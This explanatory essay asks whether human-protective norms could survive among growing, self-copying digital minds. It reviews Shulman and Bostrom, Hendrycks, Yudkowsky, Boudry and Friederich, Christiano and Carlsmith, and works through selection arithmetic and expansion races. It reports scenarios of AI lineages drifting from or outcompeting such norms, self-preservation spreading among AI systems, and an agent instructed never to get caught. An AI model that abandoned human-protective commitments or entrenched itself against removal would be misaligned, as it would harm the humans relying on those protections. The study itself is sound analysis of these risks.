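# Would Norms Protecting Humans Survive Among Growing and Competing Populations of Digital Minds?

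## The question: promises to humans in a world of copied minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be an emulation, which is a computer model of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as that person does, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that never had a biological original. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and researchers disagree about whether any existing AI system has a mind in more than a loose sense. Still, many people who study the long-run effects of AI expect digital minds to do most of the world's work one day and to outnumber humans by a wide margin. Human welfare would then depend on how those minds chose to treat people. One hope is that they would commit themselves to leaving humans secure and well off. Getting that commitment is a separate problem from keeping it in force for centuries while the minds copy and alter themselves, compete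 with one another and spread into space.

In one specific version of the commitment, digital minds control 99.99% of all resources, humans own the remaining 0.01%, and the law forbids anyone to take it from them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compares this split with two alternatives: giving everything to humans, or giving everything to "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. Someone who only wants to maximize total well-being would lose almost nothing by leaving humans the 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom's rough guess is that ordinary humans might find the 0.01% at least 90% as desirable as owning everything, because an economy of digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. Split evenly among eight billion people, 0.01% is only about twelve quadrillionths of the total each,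 but the total would be so large that even this share could be valuable.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider other floors, ranging from a fantastically good life for everyone, through one quadrillionth of the accessible universe per person, to about 10% of all natural resources and wealth for present-day humanity. They think the case for a floor gets weaker as the floor gets higher. Each of these floors is a human-protective norm, meaning a value, rule or institution that keeps humans secure and well off at some sacrifice to those who uphold it.

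If every digital mind with any power endorsed the guarantee today, very few of the minds running a century later would be the ones that made the promise. Most would be copies of copies or newer editions that replaced them, and some would have been altered in ways their originals never imagined. Would the guarantee still hold? Shulman and Bostrom consider describing a good division a lesser task than finding institutions that would protect humans indefinitely once a large and varied population of highly capable machines outnumbers and outpaces them.

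### Copying, forking, editing and speed

Anyone with a digital mind's file and a spare computer can run an identical copy, with the same memories and loyalties. From then on the two have different experiences. A copy that develops separately from its original is a fork, and all the copies and modified successors descended from one digital mind make up its lineage.

Anyone with access to a digital mind's file can change it. Bostrom and Shulman expect electronic interventions that directly reprogram a mind's goals. Copying makes hostile editing easier, since an attacker could experiment on exact copies until a manipulation worked, then use it on all the others. It also gives digital minds a defence that humans lack. A mind could wake a saved earlier version of itself, show it a modification and let it veto the change. Copying therefore makes a promise both easier to erase and easier to preserve,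 and which effect is stronger depends on who controls the files.

The population grows differently too. A human child takes nine months to arrive and about two decades to become a skilled adult. A copied mind is an adult at once. The number of minds running at a given time, *N*, is then simply the computing power available to them, *H*, divided by the computing power that each one needs, *c*:

*N* = *H* / *c*

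If *H* doubles in a year, *N* doubles. If engineers also halve *c* in that year, *N* quadruples. The formula has no term for childhood or schooling, so the population can grow as fast as factories add hardware. Shulman and Bostrom argue that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds that run on it earn enough to pay for it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Growth slows only when an additional mind earns no more than it costs to run, and by then wages may have fallen below what a human needs to live on. That's why the humans in the example live on their guaranteed share instead of their pay.

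Digital minds can be replaced as quickly as they can be copied. The owner of a computer can delete an outdated mind and load the newest version in its place, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make this frequent. A workforce could therefore lose a norm overnight without any mind changing its opinion.

Digital minds may also differ from humans in speed. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. The speed-up factor is the number of years of thought that a digital mind has for each calendar year. At a factor of 1,000, the century in the example contains 100,000 years of thought, about twenty times the length of recorded history. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate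 that doubling the speed takes close to double the hardware, up to rates well beyond the human one. A lineage can use a given stock of computers to run many slow minds or a few fast ones. Either way, it has far more years of thought per calendar year than the humans it has promised to protect.

### Three ways to lose the guarantee

**The holders stop valuing it.** One way this could happen is what researchers call value drift, a change in what a mind or lineage aims at that its earlier self would not have approved. Careless editing, propaganda, or a long series of small adjustments that each seemed harmless could cause it. But the holders might also abandon the norm for reasons their earlier selves would have respected. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a simple utilitarian, someone who counts only total well-being, should give every resource to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish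 once it is no longer useful. Even without greed, a population of conscientious digital minds could persuade itself of this over 100,000 years of moral philosophy.

**Other lineages outgrow the holders.** Here no mind changes its values. Suppose that 99% of digital minds uphold the guarantee and their numbers grow by 5% a year, while the other 1% never accepted it and grow by 15%. The two groups are equal in size after about fifty years, and after a hundred the upholders are about 1% of the population. This is selection, in which types that grow or copy faster come to make up more of a population. If the dissenters grow at 6% instead, the upholders still make up more than 97% after a century. The outcome therefore depends on how much the norm slows its holders' growth and whether anyone limits the growth of the rest. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would let whatever reproduces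 best in the very short run override the values of existing governments and electorates. The competitors might include lineages with power-maximising values, which treat growth and resources as ends in themselves.

**The law stays and nobody enforces it.** The 0.01% remains in the constitution, and a majority may even approve of it, but nobody acts when a firm or colony encroaches on human property. Enforcement takes effort and resources from the enforcer and benefits others, so each mind may leave it to the rest. It is also technically demanding. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society of digital minds would have to be able to govern what happens on any computer capable of housing them, including privately owned ones. Human courts would be far too slow for this, since a one-year lawsuit would last a thousand subjective years for a defendant running 1,000 times faster than a human. One proposed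 remedy is the treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement build jointly to interpret and enforce it.

In practice, these failures would make one another worse. Value drift in a single fork can produce fast-growing dissenters, which selection then multiplies, and as the group upholding the norm shrinks, it has fewer resources for enforcement. The failures still need different remedies. Making minds unwaveringly loyal does nothing about a rival lineage that was never loyal, and a cap on copying doesn't help if every mind has been persuaded to abandon the norm.

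The wording of the promise also matters. Suppose the law divides a basic-income fund equally among all persons, including digital ones, instead of granting humans a fixed share. If there are as many digital minds as humans, humans receive half of the fund. If the digital population then doubles every year, humans receive about a thousandth of the fund ten years later. Shulman and Bostrom make the general point that such a stipend would fall below human subsistence, without anyone breaking the rules or wishing humans ill. A fixed 0.01% doesn't shrink in this way, but it requires an ever larger majority to keep tolerating a privilege for a minority whose claim, per person, looks odder every year. Under one person, one vote, that majority would control the property system.

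Some arrangements would block several of these routes at once. One is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with one highest decision-making power. More generally, lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions stay in force for a very long time. Lock-in could preserve a tyranny as easily as a guarantee to humans.

### Labour, values and the things valued

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. The argument that humans are bound to lose because they can't compete with software as workers treats these as one. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what is valued, even though they contribute nothing to the guarding. Most workers today do the work, decide what it is for, and benefit from it. With digital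 minds, these roles could be split among different beings.

In the example, the digital minds do all the labour and humans are among the things valued. So the guarantee's survival depends on whether those who value humans can keep directing enough of the labour, not on whether humans can earn a living. Shulman and Bostrom's one concrete suggestion relies on this separation. They propose a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives themselves and are motivated to uphold the relevant norms and to build the same motivation into the generations they design. Such minds could be as productive as any rival, because caring about humans need not make them worse at their work.

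A digital mind that upholds norms protecting humans could still be at a disadvantage. It must leave human property alone, refuse profitable strategies that would endanger people, and perhaps check each new copy for drift before releasing it. A competitor without these scruples can skip all of that. The central question is whether the extra burden is trivial or fatal. This is an empirical question, separate from whether humans can hold down jobs. A mind's productivity and its values may also be harder to separate in practice than in theory, since the training that makes it productive may change what it wants.

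### What experts expect

The most direct evidence on how likely such populations are to exist is a survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025, they questioned 67 people, including digital-minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They used "digital mind" more narrowly, to mean a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only systems with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one will be created by 2030 was 20%, rising to 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

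Caviola and Saad also asked how many years it would take, after the first digital mind is created, for the combined welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of a given number of humans.

| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

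A few very slow forecasts account for the gap between the two columns. Respondents who expected fast growth cited the ease of copying and the computers that would already exist when the first mind appeared. One respondent applied the formula above to calculate that if a mind needs about 10^15 operations per second, a trillion minds need 10^27, and thought this much computing power might well be available by then.

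These medians need some discounting. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. One respondent noted that this assumption favours estimates of fast growth, because whatever made the first mind easy to create would make the next million easy too. The sample also probably leans towards people who already find digital minds plausible or important. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check on the arrival dates. In May 2024 it surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median probability that AI systems with subjective experience will exist was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The 2100 figure is close to Caviola and Saad's, although this group was much larger and had no special interest in the subject.

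A newer report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), counts AI systems as digital minds if they have enough observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence, whether or not they have experiences. Shiller's model of consumer demand gives a median of about 250 million digital minds in 2035, with an upper bound (the 97.5th percentile) of 20 billion. A separate model, based on the supply of AI chips, gives about 530 million for the same year on moderate assumptions and 14 billion on optimistic ones. These totals depend heavily on how minds are counted. If a single model on one cluster of chips plays a hundred virtual friends, Shiller counts a hundred minds, and he acknowledges that there is no obvious way to count systems that their owners can clone or fork. Any law that gave votes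 or stipends to digital minds would face the same problem.

Shiller's digital minds exist to serve people, and he expects human demand, more than computing power, to limit their number, whereas the minds in the century-long example serve only their own demand. His figures, like those of the two surveys, support the premise that digital minds could become numerous within decades, but they aren't evidence about how such minds would behave once they held power.

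### Why all the evidence is indirect

No society of digital minds exists yet, so every argument about whether the guarantee would last relies on reasoning from other fields. Evolutionary and economic theory can show what follows if lineages grow at different rates and pass on their values accurately, but not whether they will. Game theory can identify commitments that rational agents would have reason to keep, assuming certain payoffs and that the agents can inspect one another. Arguments from design concern whether a mind could keep its goals fixed while rewriting itself, not whether engineers will bother to preserve those goals.

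Experiments come closer to the real thing, since researchers can train today's AI models and test which of their values change under pressure. But those models own nothing and don't choose their successors. History offers examples of promises that strong groups made to weak ones, followed over centuries, but both sides were human and lived at the same speed. Physical estimates of travel, energy and computing can bound how fast one lineage could outgrow another, but they don't show what any lineage would want. Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence where they share an assumption, and several assume that digital minds would compete as separate lineages with distinct interests, much as firms or species do.

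## Evolutionary theory: whether selection removes norms that cost something

The fear that dissenting lineages will outgrow those that keep the guarantee rests on evolutionary theory. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, but it applies to any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates. For digital minds, it suggests that a norm will gradually disappear if it slows the growth of those who follow it, even if almost all of them are sincere. The speed of the decline matters a great deal.

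### Two futures with nobody left to enjoy them

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that people can't trust evolution to keep producing better things. Life on Earth has gone from microbes to scientists, but this is weak evidence about the odds of such progress, because survivors would see an equally good record even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Bostrom describes two ways the future could go badly without any war or disaster, and argues that nobody has strong grounds for ruling them out.

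In one of them, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, emulations compete for work, and engineers learn to isolate parts of one mind and connect them to parts of another. An emulation then has little reason to do its own arithmetic when it can rent a better arithmetic module. Next it rents language skills, and eventually a module that makes its decisions. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a highly sophisticated economy in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

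In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, music and sport suited the conditions in which humans evolved, but may not help a digital worker get copied. The most successful workers might do nothing but repetitive labour.

Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interests "eudaemonic". Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, which do whatever leaves the most copies. Humans today aren't fitness-maximizers. Hardly any man donates as much sperm as he can to sperm banks, though doing so would give him the most descendants. Bostrom explains this as a temporary mismatch between desires that evolved long ago and the opportunities technology has since created. Biological reproduction is too slow to have closed the gap, but he thinks emulations could double their numbers in days or less and so close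 it almost at once. Resources would fall behind, because even a civilization spreading in every direction at the speed of light gains them only polynomially over time, while unchecked copying is exponential.

A norm that protects humans fits the same pattern. A mind that spends part of its income on human welfare, like one that spends its evenings on music, uses resources that a rival could put into copying itself. But the amounts may be very different. An emulation that keeps human working hours gives up most of its possible output, whereas the guarantee in the earlier example takes 0.01% of resources.

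The two cases also differ in what counts as losing. Bostrom points out that eudaemonic agents could run out of resources and die, or could survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. He regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because fitness-maximizers would use up resources that could have supported better lives. A decline in their protectors' share would not by itself harm humans on a fixed guarantee, but they would lose everything once the protectors became too weak to stop anyone from taking it.

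Habits that use up resources persist in nature when they advertise something. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a lineage's generosity to humans might similarly advertise its wealth or reliability. Bostrom considers whether art and play could survive for this reason, and he is sceptical. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which copied minds don't need, and auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities with fewer resources. They could presumably also certify that a lineage keeps its contracts, so it wouldn't have to spend anything on humans to show that it does.

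### Why selfish traits might spread among AI systems

Bostrom left open whether competition of this kind is the default. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it probably is. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI development meets all three of the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection.

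Natural selection requires variation, retention and differential fitness. Hendrycks expects variation because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI and will adapt their systems accordingly. Retention means that each generation resembles the one before, though not necessarily exactly. It occurs whenever developers modify an existing system, train a new one on an old one's output or reuse a successful design. Differential fitness means that some variants spread faster than others, as when users adopt some products and abandon the rest.

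Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require selfish intent. A parasitic fluke has no malice when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow will eat them both, and neither does an AI system that takes a person's job.

He expects such traits to spread because constraints remove options. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a less scrupulous company tells its agent never to get caught. The two agents may behave identically for years, but only the second can profit from a crime that would go undetected. A promise to leave human property alone is the same kind of constraint, since it makes no difference until there is something to gain by breaking it. Self-preservation could spread without anyone planning it. If one system is easy to switch off and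 another is so entangled in a firm's daily work that removing it would be disruptive, the second is more likely to be running ten years later.

Altruism is also common in nature, and Hendrycks considers whether its main causes would protect humans. Reciprocity leads animals to help those who can return the favour, but humans would have little to offer far more capable minds, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection leads animals to make sacrifices for relatives, who carry many of the same genes, but an AI's kin would be other AIs, and protecting humans would not help spread copies of its own information. Selection between groups can favour groups whose members help one another, but a group of AIs that supported humans would do worse than a group with no humans unless the humans contributed something. Hendrycks thinks all three mechanisms could make AIs kinder to one another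 and harsher towards people. He also doesn't count on AIs reasoning their way to kindness, since that requires moral truths to exist, to favour humans and to motivate the AIs that discover them.

This is a strong argument against expecting benevolence to evolve by itself, but it is weaker when a population starts out benevolent by design, as the minds in the century-long example do. For them, the important question is how fast selection would erode the norm, and Lewontin's conditions don't determine that rate. Hendrycks observes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. But we can infer little about the rate from the number of generations unless we also know how much the variants differ and how faithfully they pass on those differences.

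### How much selection, exactly?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had pressed this point long before. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was answering a claim that selection pressure exists wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. He asked how much pressure, and turned to an equation named after George Price. In words, the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus a correction for copies that differ from their originals. In symbols:

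Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × *d*)

Here *z* is one individual's value for the trait and *Z* is the population's average. Relative fitness, *w*, is the number of copies an individual leaves divided by the average number. *d* is the difference between its copies' trait value and its own, and E is an average over all individuals. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and is zero if either doesn't vary.

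The equation separates two of the dangers to the guarantee. Let *z* be 1 for minds that uphold the norm and 0 for the rest, so that *Z* is the share of upholders. The correction term then measures value drift during copying, which is zero if copying is perfect, and the covariance measures selection. If upholders leave a fraction *s* fewer copies than others, and *s* is small, the covariance is close to −*s* × *Z* × (1 − *Z*).

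With *s* at 1%, the share upholding the norm falls by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when the population is evenly split, and by about a hundredth of a point when 99% uphold it. If everyone upholds it, the share doesn't change, however large *s* is, because there are no dissenters to outgrow the upholders.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to nanodevices, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. If designers encrypt the building instructions so that one wrong digit scrambles the whole message, faulty copies fail instead of passing on small changes. Errors might still occur outside the instructions, but he thought few would speed up copying by much. His example is an inherited defect that cuts the time to make a copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds. Selection would barely act on this defect even though it would perfectly predict faster copying,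 because the covariance between a trait and copying speed depends on the size of the differences as well as on how strongly the two are correlated.

Digital minds could copy themselves at least as accurately. But accurate copying would preserve dissent as well as loyalty, and Bostrom doubts that a population could begin without any dissenters. Some people alive today would surely become emulations, make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure if it helped them multiply. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. New dissenters could also appear without any copying error, because minds learn, acquire new capacities and combine with parts of other minds in ways that nobody can fully predict. To prevent this, a society would have to ban experiment and enhancement, and he finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

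Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about whether selection could build complex adaptations, which takes a long time. He says a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene that depends on it arise. A commenter on his post replied that important changes may need no new machinery. If engineers build self-copying devices with a switch that stops them, a single device with a broken switch could have descendants that multiply unchecked. Dropping a promise to humans is more like breaking that switch than building a complex adaptation. Copying errors would rarely produce a working mind that lacks only that promise, but an editor could produce one on purpose.

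### What a norm can cost without disappearing

The next figures are a rough calculation, not a published estimate. Let *c* now stand for the fraction by which upholding the norm slows a lineage's growth. If a rival lineage grows at rate *r*, the upholders grow at (1 − *c*)*r*. By the time the rival has doubled *n* times, the upholders have doubled only (1 − *c*)*n* times. If both began at the same size, the upholders' size relative to the rival is then:

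2^(−*cn*)

In this formula, the loss per doubling is the same whether doublings take days or centuries, so what matters is how many doublings are possible. Yudkowsky noted that self-copying devices would run out of atoms after only a small number of generations.

A generous limit on the energy digital minds could use is the output of every galaxy they could ever reach. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. A galaxy like the Milky Way gives off very roughly 10^37 watts of starlight, and about 20 billion galaxies may be within reach, depending on how the universe expands. Together they would supply 2 × 10^47 watts, which is 10^34 times present use, or about 113 doublings. These inputs are rough, but a tenfold error in any one of them would change the result by only about three doublings.

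| Cost to growth (*c*) | Upholders' size relative to rivals after 113 doublings, from an equal start | Upholders' share of all minds, if they start at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 4% |

A norm that slows its upholders' growth by one part in 10,000 would remain almost as common after expansion through the whole reachable universe, while one that slows it by a tenth would nearly vanish. In the earlier example, in which upholders grew by 5% a year and dissenters by 6%, *c* is about 16%. The upholders still made up 97% of the population after a century because the dissenters had doubled only eight times. After 113 doublings, the upholders' share would be about 0.03%.

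The dissenters' starting share matters as much as the cost. At a cost of 10%, dissenters grow about 2,500 times as much as upholders over the whole expansion. Dissenters who start as one in a billion would end as about 2.5 in a million. A population that is nearly unanimous before it expands can therefore keep a norm with a high cost, provided that few new dissenters appear during the expansion.

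The 0.01% guarantee could have a very small *c*. If upholders give 0.01% of their income each year and would otherwise have reinvested all of it, *c* is 0.01%. If they set the resources aside once and reinvest everything afterwards, their growth rate doesn't fall. Enforcement is likely to cost more than the gift. On top of checking copies and forgoing profits, upholders may have to keep enough force in reserve to deter thieves. Nobody has estimated the total for a society of digital minds.

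The formula also assumes that the cost always reduces growth in the same proportion, which may not hold in space. A lineage that spends 1% of its income on humans may be able to launch ships just as fast as its rivals, making *c* close to zero. But if whoever arrives first keeps a galaxy permanently, a slight delay could reduce the lineage's growth by far more than 1%.

### When growth ends but replacement doesn't

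Once every reachable resource has an owner, lineages can no longer outgrow one another by claiming more. Selection then requires a substantial part of the population to die repeatedly, because only deaths make room for newcomers. Yudkowsky imagines nanomachines that eat the whole Earth and then only repair themselves after asteroid strikes. He defines a generation as the time it takes to create as many new individuals as the population contains, and in this scenario less than one generation might pass before the Sun dies.

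Digital minds are unlikely to be that static if, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, owners keep replacing outdated ones. Suppose that in each complete round of replacement, upholders win a fraction *s* fewer places per existing mind than dissenters do. After *k* rounds, the ratio of upholders to dissenters is (1 − *s*)^*k* times its starting value. If *s* is 0.01%, the ratio is still 90% of its starting value after 1,000 rounds, but 37% after 10,000 and about 0.005% after 100,000.

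A norm whose disadvantage is trivial throughout the expansion will thus die out if competition for places continues long enough. If the whole population is replaced once a year, 100,000 rounds take 100,000 years, which is very short compared with the billions of years that stars will keep shining. If only 1% of minds are replaced each year, the same decline takes about ten million years. Only continued replacement could produce the millions or billions of generations that Hendrycks envisages, because growth alone, starting from today's energy use, has room for about a hundred.

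Replacing minds does not by itself weaken the norms. If each lineage owns its computers and refills them with its own copies, each lineage's share of the population stays the same, even if every mind is replaced every week. The norms decline only if lineages compete for one another's places, by outbidding them for hardware, winning over their members or seizing what they own. Secure property would stop the decline, and so would a rule that every new mind inherits its predecessor's obligations, if someone could enforce it.

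### Domestication as the better comparison

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They argue that the conditions are so minimal that very different processes satisfy them. Their analysis uses Darwinian spaces, a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. Relevant dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features instead of luck.

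AI development is far from the typical biological case on several of these. Animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, but AI companies borrow methods from competitors, so lineages mix. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas biological change usually comes in small steps. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that somebody with foresight does the selecting.

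Dogs bred by humans vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, so their evolution meets Lewontin's conditions. It has still produced many animals that are meek, obedient and slow to bite, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or don't let them reproduce. Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by whether people control reproduction. House cats, most of which choose their own mates, are only partly domesticated. An animal population that escapes and breeds freely has gone feral, and its selection is again undirected. By this test current AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

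Hendrycks could answer that companies under competitive pressure will breed dangerous systems whatever they intend. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They grant that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and ways of going wrong and its makers poorly understand its inner workings. But farmers bred useful animals and crops for millennia without knowing about genes. Boudry and Friederich also admit that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since a military that bred AI systems for lethality would fully control their reproduction.

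Boudry has since defended the comparison against biologists who take evolutionary risk more seriously than he does. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in 2026, he discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Their paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection emerges spontaneously in open environments. Boudry welcomes this distinction as much the same as his own, though he thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. The three also warn that evolving AI might become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence, so their warning doesn't depend on digital minds that could make promises.

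### When digital minds control their own copying

In the century-long example, humans no longer decide which minds reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that in such a case, an AI system that escaped human control would not necessarily fall back under blind selection, because intelligent agents could plan their own evolution. A superintelligence, for instance, could design its successors. On this view, a lineage that valued the guarantee would build that value into each new generation.

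That reply works well for a single lineage but much less well for a population of many, because no lineage plans the population as a whole. Even if each lineage designed its successors with perfect foresight, those that devoted the fewest resources to humans could end up with most of the computers. Similarly, managers plan their own firms carefully, but no manager decides which firms will dominate an industry. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition between planners can have results that none of them intended, but they discuss this mainly for human companies answerable to human customers and regulators. Their argument doesn't guarantee that customers and regulators will care about people once humans are no longer in charge.

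The dog comparison has another limit. Breeders punish dogs that bite them, but some have also bred dogs to be vicious towards other animals and strangers while staying loyal to their owners. If digital minds bred digital minds, humans would be in the strangers' position. A society of digital minds would have good reason to weed out members that cheated or attacked other digital minds, but that reason wouldn't automatically extend to protecting people who had little to offer and no power to retaliate.

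Breeding may also leave old traits in place. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, observes that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still sometimes bite and cattle fight for their lives. He contrasts this with AI, which needn't start from a wild ancestor with a survival instinct. This contrast is less reassuring for emulations, which are copied from humans with a full set of evolved drives.

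Boudry and Friederich cite borrowing between lineages as an objection to Hendrycks, but it helps the guarantee in one respect. If upholders can copy a rival's better chips and working methods, they don't fall behind merely because the rival was cleverer, and their remaining handicap is what they give up to follow the norm. But values can be copied too, and upholders who adopt a rival's most productive mental modules may also adopt its indifference to humans.

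If domestication depends on control of reproduction, the digital counterpart would be some shared control over how all lineages copy themselves. Bostrom similarly argues that society partly determines which traits are fit, and that it could tax fitness-maximizers and subsidize eudaemonic agents. A society of digital minds could likewise tax any lineage that refused to contribute to human welfare, heavily enough that refusing brought no advantage. The covariance in the Price equation would then be zero. If the tax were higher, or if other lineages preferred to trade with those that kept their promises, the covariance would be positive and the norm would spread.

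But a region that imposed such a tax would grow more slowly than neighbours that didn't, and the same competition would reappear between regions. This is why Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could steer evolution for good, though minds that foresee the problem may have easier ways to deal with it. Foresight could also make matters worse, because, as he points out, a power that expects its rivals to outcompete it may abandon values that put it at a disadvantage before it has lost anything.

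Evolutionary theory predicts that lineages upholding the norm will become a smaller share of the population if lineages faithfully pass on whether they uphold it and upholding it slows their growth. Whether those conditions will hold, and whether the decline would take a century or ten million years, depends on how digital minds organize copying, property and enforcement, none of which has a term in the Price equation.

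## Models of competition between agents that plan ahead

Selection favors lineages that grow faster now, whatever they plan to do with their gains later. But digital minds would understand selection, and a lineage that foresees competition can choose when to spend resources on upholding its norms. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its income on others and grows by 9%. After a century, the generous lineage is 40% as rich as its rival. If it had reinvested everything for that century before starting to spend, it would be as rich as its rival and have two and a half times as much to spend on others.

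### Copying whatever wins

Strategy stealing began as a proof technique in the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy themselves, since an extra mark never hurts. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies a similar idea to competition over the long-run future.

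He supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that AI with opposing goals controls 1%. Using a result by Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred players can expect a hundredth of the final influence, so humans can expect 99%. They might do better by joining forces to shut the AI down.

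The assumption is that the groups can copy the AI's strategy even though their final goals differ. This is plausible when influence is flexible, meaning that the same money, energy and computers can later serve almost any goal. A lineage that wants to protect humans and one that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips should then behave identically until they have the resources. Christiano treats the assumption as something researchers would have to make true. For example, humans whose own AI systems didn't share their goals couldn't match a hostile AI's thinking. Digital minds that uphold the guarantee would be in a better position, because they could think as fast as their rivals.

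If upholders begin with 99% of resources and copy whatever the dissenters do, their expected final share is therefore 99%. But in a winner-take-all contest, the same symmetry gives the dissenters a 1% chance of owning everything, and humans would bear that risk.

Christiano also concedes that agents who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it. He regards this as a one-time loss that leaves the basic argument intact. But a lineage that looks after humans alive today has a short-term preference, and it can't postpone all of the spending on them.

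### How much a good intention slows a spaceship

In 2012, Carl Shulman estimated how small the handicap of having goals other than expansion might be in a race to settle other galaxies. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations setting out at the same time into an empty universe. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves from the material at each stop.

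Any such probe needs a vast amount of software, star maps and engineering knowledge. Shulman suggested that an instruction to create happy lives at the end of the journey might add a billionth to that data, which would itself be a small part of the probe's mass. He guessed that the instruction would slow travel by a trillionth. While the pure expanders covered 10 billion light years, probes with the instruction would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, and luck with meteorites and the spacing of stars would matter far more than that.

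Shulman's figures are illustrations rather than engineering estimates, but his argument would hold even if they were far off. If the penalty were a million times greater, the well-meaning probes would end up 10,000 light years behind, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

Over an unlimited distance, a difference of even a trillionth would let the faster probes eventually surround the slower ones. Shulman answers that the distance is finite, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach.

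The pure expanders could also gain speed through waste, such as by dismantling solar systems to push a few rockets slightly faster. Shulman thought the other civilization would match them at first, because extra speed would win it more resources for happy lives. He expected it to stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out and burning fuel gained it less. One early reply pointed out that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. But engineers may find it easier to program patience into probes than to find patient humans.

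The happy people in Shulman's example don't exist until the race is nearly over, so nobody suffers by waiting. The guarantee, however, protects humans who are alive throughout the race and need to eat. Keeping them alive would take few resources. Humanity uses about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output, and all the sunlight that reaches Earth is about one part in two billion. But early on, before digital minds have built much industry in space, Earth may hold nearly all the material and energy they can reach. Leaving human land alone would then mean giving up a larger share of their resources than it would later, at the time when a small lead could matter most.

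### Races that everyone regrets, and advantages that last

In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete in the long run, and complained that people often conflate two problems. One is a race that every participant would rather avoid. For example, two powers that fear each other both build up arsenals, although each would prefer that both had smaller ones, or two lineages burn galaxies for speed, although both would rather go slower and have more left. Coordination can solve this problem because everyone gains from a credible agreement to stop. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

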